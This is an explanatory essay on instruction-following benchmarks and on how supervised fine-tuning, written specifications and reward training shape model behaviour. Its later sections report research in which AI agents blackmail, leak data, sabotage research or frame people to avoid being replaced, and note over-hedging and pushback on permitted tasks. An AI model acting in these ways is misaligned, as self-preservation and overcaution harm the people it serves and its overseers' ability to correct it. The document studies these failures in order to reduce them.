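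Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models come in a wide range of sizes. The scores below come from the developers' model cards for the 0.8B, 4B and 27B models, and from Alibaba Cloud's announcement of the largest model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. The three largest models use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Total parameters | Used per token | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
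| 0.8 billion | all | 42.3 | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 billion | all | 66.5 | 78.6 | 41.3 |
| 4 billion | all | 79.1 | 89.8 | 59.2 |
| 9 billion | all | 82.5 | 91.5 | 64.5 |
| 27 billion | all | 86.1 | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 85.3 | 91.9 | 70.2 |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 86.7 | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| 397 billion | 17 billion | 87.8 | 92.6 | 76.5 |

Instruction-following improves steeply up to 27 billion parameters and then levels off. The 397-billion-parameter model has the best exam score but only ties the 27-billion-parameter model on IFBench. The two smallest models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the smallest scored higher on IFEval without doing so, at 52.1.

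Newer model generations have raised scores at least as much as larger size has. On IFBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model beat the older 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 59.2 to 51.7. Scores did not rise with every generation, however. They fell from Qwen3.5's 76.5 to 69.1 for Qwen3.6 27B, possibly because the test settings differed, then rose to 79.5 for Qwen3.8 27B. The Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 scores are the developers' figures, as reproduced by Qubrid, a cloud company.

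Vasileva's results for combined constraints show the same pattern. These figures are percentages over requests with one to twelve constraints:

| Model | Individual constraints met | All constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4 | 12.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.4 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 |
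| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6 | 31.6 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0 | 49.6 |

A Llama 3.1 model with nearly six times as many parameters as another scored less than one point higher on complete requests, while GPT-5.5 scored 41 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.5 met six constraints at once more than half the time. For twelve of the 15 models, the success rate fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

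Newer models usually differ from older ones in pretraining, demonstrations and training on rewards, so these gains can't be credited to better base models. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar constraints. To isolate the effect of the base model, researchers need to give models of different sizes the same fine-tuning, as the T0 and Tk-Instruct projects did on a smaller scale.

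IFBench scores are another reason to doubt that more capable models automatically follow instructions better. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reported in May that scores cluster by developer. Anthropic's leading models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top of a broader index of ability. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 77.2%, about the same as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, told Ai2 that training for coding and tool use rarely improves precise instruction-following. In late November 2026, the highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3.

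Different tests can also rank the same models very differently. Claude 4.7 Opus came second of 15 models in Vasileva's experiment, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite met all the constraints only 24.1% of the time. Results seem to depend heavily on the choice of constraints, so one score is weak evidence about steerability in general.

### Unusual combinations of goals

People often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* tests common and rare combinations of changes equally. It treats a text as a point in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The researchers measure each dimension with a formula and scale the results from 0 to 1.

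The source text is at z₀, the user's goal at z\* and the model's rewrite at ẑ. The steering error is the distance between the rewrite and the goal, ‖ẑ − z\*‖. The researchers split it into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = error at right angles to that direction / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration measures whether the model changed the text too much or too little in the way requested. Orthogonality measures unrequested changes as a share of the total change.

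Suppose a text scores 0.3 on both reading difficulty and formality. The user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, but the rewrite scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model fell a quarter short of the requested change. Orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71, because formality changed as much as difficulty did.

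The main test had 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Every request named three of the four dimensions and used words such as "slightly" and "much" to set the size of the change. Larger Llama models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 at 8 billion parameters to 0.455 at 70 billion. But side effects stayed large: the best median orthogonality for any model was 0.718, slightly worse than in the example above, so even that model typically moved the text at least as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, the best model, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random.

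Llama 3.3 70B made larger errors when asked for rare combinations of attributes. Its error was 0.404 when the request changed reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. When asked only to make a text harder to read, the model also tended to make it more formal. Harder texts are usually more formal in ordinary writing, so a good predictor of text would have learned the association.

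Inability does not explain all of this. Llama 3.1 8B wrote four versions of each text, and the researchers kept the one closest to the goal. The median error fell to 0.404, lower than any model achieved in one attempt. The small model could produce these rewrites but usually didn't. Detailed prompts improved calibration but left large side effects.

Training the same 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for low steering error helped more. In a simpler version of the test with only difficulty and formality, the average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Side effects became about as common for ordinary combinations as for unusual ones, mainly because they got worse for ordinary ones, where orthogonality rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The original model's side effects had been low partly because it copied the source text unchanged 13% of the time.

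The formulas measure only surface features, and the requests did not mention them, so a user might be happy with a rewrite that scores badly. The models are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, so although size did not solve the problem within these families, the results don't show how well current models do.

### What post-training takes away

People can also steer a model by showing it examples. If someone wants an email in their own style, a few of their old emails may specify it better than any description. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) distinguishes this from the few-shot prompting that gets a base model to translate or answer questions, where the examples bring out something the model already does well. To imitate one person, the model has to use new information in the prompt to depart from its usual answer.

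The researchers gathered more than 90 tasks of this kind, such as predicting one person's answers to a survey from that person's earlier answers. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The harm to learning from examples was therefore mostly limited to tasks where the examples should change the model's expectations.

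Post-training also narrowed the range of outputs. Asked to name, for example, a prime number or a make and model of car, the post-trained Gemma and Qwen models gave about five or six different valid answers in 100 attempts, and Llama gave 24. The base models' answers varied more, but fewer than 20% were valid when the models were given no examples.

The remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, is itself a form of supervised fine-tuning. A training sequence usually starts with a description of a task, followed by many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers. The loss covers only the outputs, and training lasts one epoch. At the first output, the model has seen only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything the description allows. It can then use each output to improve its prediction of the next. One sequence in five has no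 description, so the model has to rely on the outputs alone.

On tasks from new sources, the resulting models usually matched the base models at steering by example and sometimes beat them. With only a description, they gave between 32 and 41 different valid answers per 100 attempts. But they lost much of the ability to follow explicit constraints that ordinary post-training provides, as these IFEval scores show:

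| Model | Base | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 | 80.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.6 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 79.3 | 37.7 |

Sorensen and colleagues do not know whether one model can have both strengths. They tested only one model from each family, all with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether larger models lose less. The standard versions had also been trained on rewards, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from demonstrations. It does show that supervised fine-tuning does not always cause the loss.

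A post-trained model can therefore be easier to steer with a description but harder to steer with examples. Qwen3 14B's high IFEval score before post-training also fits the suspicion that Qwen's pretraining data contains demonstrations.

### Where larger models did worse

The clearest case of larger models following instructions less well involves text that only looks like an instruction. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as translating or polishing a document. Each document contained three stray notes of the kind found in real files, such as an editor's comment or a leftover "Output as JSON". A response passed only if it did the task, kept the right format and obeyed none of the notes.

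When Qwen3 models did not write out their reasoning, their average pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. According to the researchers, small models treated the document, including the notes, as one block of text, while larger ones looked for structure in it and took the notes as commands. The ability to infer what people want can evidently lead a model to infer requests that nobody made. Larger models also gave more similar probabilities to the correct response and the distracted one.

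Reasoning worsened results for Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their parameters for each token. It improved results for the three models that use only some of their parameters, including the largest model. Training on rewards recovered up to 15.5% without reducing general instruction-following. The strongest commercial models did better overall, but none of the models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, was fully robust. Suitable training and reasoning seem to reduce the problem. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers checked 200 of its judgments for each of several models.

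Some early failures disappeared as models grew. The hindsight neglect task asked models to decide whether a bet was worth taking, based on the odds. In every example in the prompt, a good bet had won or a bad bet had lost, so judging by the result also gave the correct answer. The test question then gave a case where the odds and the result disagreed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces results in which models start near chance and fall below it at around 10²² training operations, about a thirtieth of GPT-3's pretraining. The larger models had learned the wrong rule, judging by the result, more effectively from the examples. Su and colleagues note that scores on some tasks of this type later recovered as models grew further.

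Other reversals are specific to one constraint. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) asked models to write text that scored within a narrow range on a readability formula. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Claude and Gemini avoided forbidden words more than 99% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 82% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better than the 8B model on readability and slightly worse on forbidden words. These results seem to reflect differences in training and habitual style more than a general effect of size.

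### Ability, disposition and faithfulness

Much of the conflict in this evidence disappears if we distinguish a model's ability to follow an instruction, its tendency to do so, and its faithfulness to what the user meant. Suppose someone asks for a translation of an email that contains the note "Output as JSON". A model that can't translate the language lacks the ability. A base model that adds another paragraph to the email instead of translating it lacks the tendency. A model that returns an accurate translation in JSON has both, but it isn't faithful to what the user meant, because the user only wanted the note translated.

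The evidence that more capable base models are easier to steer is strongest for their ability to follow instructions. Larger models make better use of the same prompt, handle more varied wording and satisfy harder constraints, at least up to the sizes where scores level off.

A model's disposition to follow instructions depends more on later training than on the base model. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, and current models of similar ability differ by over 20 points on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model could also produce rewrites closer to the goal than the ones it usually gave. In such cases, a better base model may not fix the main problem.

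Greater capability can make a model more or less faithful to what the user wants. A model that can infer that a rule about people's names also covers company names can, by the same kind of inference, mistake a stray comment for a command. Automatic tests are least informative about faithfulness, because a program can check that a response is valid JSON but not whether the user wanted JSON.

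## What demonstrations leave unspecified

A demonstration shows how to respond to one request, but usually not why the response is right. Suppose a model is trained on a demonstration of refusing to give out a colleague's home address. It may learn to protect people's privacy, or only to refuse requests for addresses. Both fit the demonstration, but they lead to different responses when someone asks for a shop's address or for the colleague's medical records.

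Fine-tuning on demonstrations is subject to underdetermination, which means that the same evidence fits more than one explanation. The loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the demonstrated responses, so two models that give them the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently they behave elsewhere. The model's behavior elsewhere therefore depends on what it learned before fine-tuning.

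Marks and colleagues' persona selection model treats this as a question of probability. Roughly, fine-tuning makes a model behave like the kind of assistant most likely to have produced the demonstrations. If d is a disposition and D is the set of demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives:

P(d | D) ∝ P(D | d) · P(d)

P(d) is the probability of disposition d before fine-tuning, and P(D | d) measures how well d predicts the demonstrations D. If two dispositions predict the demonstrations equally well, the ratio of their probabilities stays as pretraining left it, even after thousands more similar demonstrations. A neural network does not literally do this calculation, but the formula is a useful guide to which dispositions demonstrations can distinguish.

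### The cheese experiment

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) built a small example of the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their demonstrations were conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, from favoring American things, or from just liking those cheeses, with no wider value involved.

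The researchers wrote two specifications, which are documents describing how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by a fondness for America. For each specification, they generated varied documents discussing it and trained a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on them. They call this stage model spec midtraining. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

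The two models ended up with different values. On subjects the cheese conversations did not cover, such as art, transportation and fashion, the first model consistently preferred the more affordable option. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Training on the documents alone did not produce the full effect. The researchers took copies of the model trained on the documents and fine-tuned them on general instruction data that didn't mention cheese. These copies showed the intended values less often than those fine-tuned on the cheese conversations. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened a value that the documents had described.

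Suppose, as an invented example, that the affordability documents make the affordability explanation three times as probable as the American one. Both explain the cheese conversations equally well, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 after any number of them. Now suppose a new demonstration shows the assistant picking a cheap French cheese over an expensive American one. If that choice has a probability of 0.9 under the affordability explanation and 0.1 under the American one, the odds rise to 27 to 1.

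One well-chosen demonstration can therefore rule out a rival explanation that thousands of ambiguous ones leave open. But the developer has to think of that explanation first, which is easy in the cheese example and much harder with a broad aim such as honesty.

The documents in this experiment explicitly connected the cheese preferences to a value, which gave the model a strong hint. Ordinary web text rarely explains a developer's demonstrations in advance. The experiment shows that earlier training can determine which explanation a model learns from demonstrations, but it does not show which one a model would learn without such documents.

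### From conversations to agents

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In their tests, a model works as an email agent for a company and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges with a user, so the model had to generalize to long tasks with tools, where behaving well meant accepting its own replacement.

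The specification for this experiment gave reasons as well as conclusions. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its own ending.

The strongest comparison method was based on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the demonstrations include written-out reasoning. These are the average rates of harmful behavior:

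| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped Qwen2.5 a lot and Qwen3 less, since Qwen3 had already improved a good deal from demonstrations with reasoning. On both models, training on the documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. Developers may prefer to leave reasoning out of the training data, because training a model to write approved reasoning could make its reasoning a less reliable guide to what it is doing.

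The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, always using 41 million tokens of documents. Adding the documents helped at every size. With them, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer with plain demonstrations and about 10 times fewer with demonstrations that included reasoning. These figures don't count the documents, and the researchers trained only once at each size.

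With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero without the documents. Detailed demonstrations can eventually match the documents' effect, at least on this test. The test also suits the method fairly well, because the specification directly addressed self-preservation, the motive that the scenarios were built to provoke.

### Gemini without training on rewards

Developers normally follow supervised fine-tuning with training on rewards, which could settle much of what demonstrations leave open. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, directly tests how much the later training changes. The company's interpretability team took the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual supervised data, and compared them with the public versions, which had been through every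 stage of training.

The comparison covered several kinds of behavior:

- In short ethical dilemmas, another model judged how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it noticed that it was in a test.
- Safety tests counted unsafe responses to harmful requests, along with refusals of harmless requests that only looked dangerous.
- In a programming task, the model had to speed up a program, and a judge looked for cheating. The model could not edit the script that timed its work.
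- The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, and searched the responses and reasoning for unwanted behavior.

The two versions behaved very similarly throughout. Google DeepMind had not expected this and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related properties come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The team warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

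The warning is sensible, because at Anthropic, training on rewards for harmless behavior continued to improve Claude models after supervised fine-tuning. Even given the Gemini result, rewards may have helped shape the model, since supervised data can contain responses from a teacher model trained on rewards. The student would then learn some effects of that training by imitation.

### Traits inherited from a teacher

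If supervised data causes an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that show it and delete them. In a follow-up that month, Google DeepMind reported that this often works surprisingly badly, and investigated three traits to find out why:

- **Negative emotion.** Testers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model summarized documents dated 2026, and a judge counted how often it doubted that the year really was 2026. There were 800 prompts.
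- **Blackmail.** The model faced a modified version of the scenario in which an agent can use blackmail to protect itself.

Gemini 3 Flash showed all three traits after supervised fine-tuning alone, while Olmo 3 did not. The team therefore mixed parts of the two training recipes. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's supervised data and made several training sets that differed only in the responses. One kept Olmo's original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others used new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The team fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model separately on each set.

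Blackmail and date confusion persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and largely disappeared with Olmo's original responses. The prompts were identical, so the difference had to come from the responses. Across the newly generated sets, students tended to show more of a trait when their teachers did, although they showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, but hardly changed with the choice of teacher. It may come from gaps in Gemini's prompts, or from frustrated responses that appear only with those prompts.

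Olmo's low blackmail rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model almost never noticed the opportunity. Failure to notice explains less about the Gemini model trained on Olmo's data, which noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini models and was the least likely of them to act on it when it did.

### Replacing responses and deleting prompts

To find the examples that mattered, the team next sorted the 10,000 prompts by features of the Gemini or Olmo response, such as whether it mentioned a date, played a role or refused. For most groups, they ran four versions of the training. Two started from Gemini's responses and either swapped in Olmo's for that group or deleted the group's prompts. The other two started from Olmo's responses and did the reverse.

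The important group for date confusion was the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail it was the 540 where a response played a role. Replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's in only the relevant group removed the trait, and using Gemini's responses in only that group was enough to produce it. Deleting the group's prompts had almost no effect.

This makes sense if demonstrations leave behavior unspecified. Deleting every example that mentions a date leaves the model with no demonstration of how to handle dates, so it has to generalize from the other 9,266 responses. Those responses came from a model that doubted the date, and something in them evidently still led the trained model toward the same doubt. Replacing the responses in the date examples gives the model demonstrations of the desired behavior.

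Blackmail was also easier to pass on than date confusion. When the team mixed the two sets of responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while a smaller share was enough to pass on blackmail. Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, increased blackmail even when all the other responses came from Olmo. In all 89 cases, at least one of the two original responses was a refusal, so a filter for bad behavior would probably have kept these examples. The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it has a strong tendency to play roles, and that many different examples can pass on this tendency.

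### Which explanations survive

Before running these experiments, Google DeepMind listed seven possible reasons why deleting examples fails.

| Explanation | Claim | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the model learns from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Responses carry the trait in patterns unrelated to their meaning | Weakened |
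| Persona from pretraining | Fine-tuning tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts the Gemini character it met in pretraining | Simple versions weakened |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The remaining responses suggest an assistant that would also have the trait | Still possible |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened, except for negative emotion |
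| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait even when the responses to them are good | Weakened, except for negative emotion |
| Fixed in pretraining | The trait appears whatever the fine-tuning data | Weakened for blackmail and date confusion |

The last three explanations do not easily explain blackmail and date confusion, because these traits appeared and disappeared while the base model and prompts stayed the same. The base model does seem to matter for negative emotion, since Olmo's base model showed much less of it than Gemini's after training on the same data.

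Subliminal learning is one possible explanation. In Anthropic's experiments, a student model picked up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, in which careful filtering and manual inspection revealed no sign of those traits. This failed when the student and teacher had different base models. A student based on GPT-4.1 nano learned from a teacher based on the same model, but a student based on Qwen2.5 did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed its traits to Gemini 3 Flash even though the two started from different weights, so subliminal learning is unlikely to be the main cause.

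The three traits did not rise and fall together, as they should have if the model had simply learned that it was Gemini and taken on the whole character. That leaves two main explanations for blackmail and date confusion, which are hard to tell apart. The model may generalize from mild examples of the trait itself, or it may infer a general character from the responses and add traits that fit. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, which is mild evidence for the second explanation, but the team does not consider it conclusive.

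These results are preliminary, and the team chose the groups of prompts by guessing what might matter. *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* describes a simple way for other researchers to study similar effects using open models, without access to Google's training data. The teacher is Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion.

### Teaching reasons along with actions

If replacing responses works better than deleting them, developers still have to decide what the new responses should contain. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests like those above.

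The researchers first considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded Claude 4's misbehavior, or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills. They think the main cause was that nearly all of the model's training in good behavior consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar agent scenario it fell back on pretraining and continued the text as a dramatic story about an AI. In one version of the tests, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on rewards also reduced misbehavior, which counts against the idea that later training had caused it.

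The researchers then fine-tuned the model on several kinds of data. The rates below are averages over three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, where it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
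| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows show that the right action may teach little by itself. In both datasets, the assistant always declined to do harm in scenarios much like the test. To get the better responses, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as to think carefully and act openly within established rules, and removed it before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation, whereas the plain ones often just continued the task. An assistant that just continues its task might be acting on principle, or it might not have considered the harmful option. An explanation of its choice helps to rule out the second possibility.

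The advice data was much less like the test. A user described a dilemma in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and Claude gave advice. Claude itself faced no dilemma and used no tools. The most important step was a final revision, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the revision, the misbehavior rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no added training.

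The model trained on the advice data also misbehaved less on a broader automated assessment than models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of scenario data. Anthropic had used that scenario data to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios. Training on situations that resemble a test can therefore improve the score more than the behavior, which makes the test less useful.

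### Changing what the model expects of an AI

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing what the model falls back on when its demonstrations don't cover a situation. They trained base models on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, then fine-tuned them on ordinary chats. With a large set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation.

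The models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same information rewritten as chats. The researchers suggest that a base model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats may teach it that the assistant tends to make such information up, but they do not fully understand the difference. Even after fine-tuning on good examples, the models also gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs than about their own, so they had not completely taken on the character the documents described.

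The benefits lasted through training on rewards, which could have erased them. Variety also helped at that stage. Adding descriptions of tools to simple chat prompts made behavior in the agent scenarios improve slightly faster, even though the tools were useless for the task.

Most of these experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers can't rule out harmful behavior in situations they did not test. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

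The two accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* concentrates on the methods that generalized best, after the researchers had tried many versions of their data, while Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out. Underdetermination would also lead us to expect a change limited to narrow contexts, because "behave this way in conversations like these" fits the demonstrations as well as any general principle does, just as a plain liking for certain cheeses fits the cheese conversations.

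### Written specifications

A developer can state a general principle directly instead of hoping that a model will infer it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents that do this. People and models can use them to write demonstrations or judge responses, as Claude did when it revised the advice data. A base model can also learn their contents from documents, as in the cheese experiment.

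Developers disagree about what a specification should contain. Detailed rules leave less room for interpretation, but no list of rules covers every situation. Explanations might help a model behave correctly in new situations, or might be too vague to constrain its behavior.

Li and colleagues compared these approaches using three specifications built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third expanded each rule into many narrower ones to match the length of the version with reasons. The researchers trained Qwen models on each, with equal amounts of data. In the email-agent tests, both longer versions reduced harmful behavior compared with the bare rules.

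Giving reasons for the rules worked better than narrowing them at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time. Narrower rules reduced the rate to 12%, and reasons reduced it to 2%. For Qwen3, the rate fell from 6% to 2% with narrower rules and to zero with reasons. This is good evidence for including reasons, although the specification tested had only five rules and was much simpler than the ones companies publish.

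### Contradictions and ambiguities

A written specification can also conflict with itself. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched for such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. The values came from a list of 3,307 that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones, which sets fairness against business success. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly favored the lower price, while GPT-4.1's emphasized profit.

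The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They scored each response from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favoring it, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. The responses of at least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 requests. On over 70,000, some models' responses favored a value that other models' responses opposed.

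Some of this disagreement is probably intentional, since the companies want different things from their models. The researchers found better evidence of faults in a specification by checking the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five broke it between 5 and 13 times as often on the requests that caused the most disagreement. If five models respond differently and every response breaks a rule, there may be no response that follows all the rules.

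The researchers found direct contradictions in the Model Spec. It tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. When someone asks for risky material that could have a legitimate use in research, answering might help to cause harm, but refusing fails to assume good intentions. The models seemed to settle such conflicts arbitrarily. Demonstrations written under these rules would give a model mixed signals, because two careful writers could respond to the same request in opposite ways and both cite the Model Spec.

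The evidence is biased towards Claude, which supplied the list of values and did most of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues also note that pretraining and other differences between models could explain part of the disagreement.

Even where the rules don't conflict, readers may interpret them differently. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether responses complied with the Model Spec, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

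κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The three judges' kappa was 0.42. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, they agreed about 71% of the time.

In one case, a user asked a model to rework some text, and the model pushed back. Two models judged the response. Gemini approved, citing a principle that a model should act like a conscientious employee, who may object when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude disagreed, because the user only wanted to transform text they had supplied, which the Model Spec allows. Using Gemini to select demonstrations would therefore teach a model to push back in such cases, while using Claude would teach it to comply.

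## How far imitation goes compared with training on rewards

Supervised fine-tuning makes a given text more likely. Training on rewards has the model write its own responses and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses side by side:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y | x)], where y comes from the demonstrations

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], where the model π writes y itself

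The advantage A measures how much better a response scored than the model's other responses to the same prompt. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of responses, and response i with reward rᵢ gets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model tries a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It would still learn from a demonstration, because the correct text comes from outside the model.

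### What rewards added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters compared each model's responses with those of the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. The reward-trained models, called InstructGPT, did best, followed by the models trained only on demonstrations, GPT-3 with a well-chosen prefix, and plain GPT-3. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes, and raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

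The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but it had trained on rewards as well as demonstrations, so its win does not show what demonstrations can do alone. The effect of rewards is clearer in the comparison between the two largest fine-tuned models, in which the reward-trained one won 73.4% of the time (±2 points).

Even this figure reflects differences in data as well as method. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, while the reward model trained on rankings for 33,000 and the final stage used another 31,000 prompts from customers. OpenAI did not test whether putting the same effort into more demonstrations would have closed the gap.

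Training on rewards also seems to have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that raters favored cautious answers, as OpenAI had instructed them to, and that the reward model learned this preference. A reward stage doesn't always change much, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini's safety-related behavior.

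### The need for a demonstrator

Imitation requires a demonstrator, either a person or a system, that can already do the task. The supervised loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrator's responses, including the mistakes, so minimizing it does not push the model to do better than the demonstrator.

Training on rewards only requires a way to judge the result. A program can check the answer to a math problem or run tests on code, even if nobody has written a good solution. Where no automatic check exists, the judge's knowledge limits this training, much as the demonstrator's knowledge limits imitation. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked.

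### Demonstrations that teach guessing

A demonstrator may also know facts that the model hasn't learned. If a demonstration uses such a fact to answer an obscure question correctly, training on it teaches the model to answer confidently without the knowledge to support the answer.

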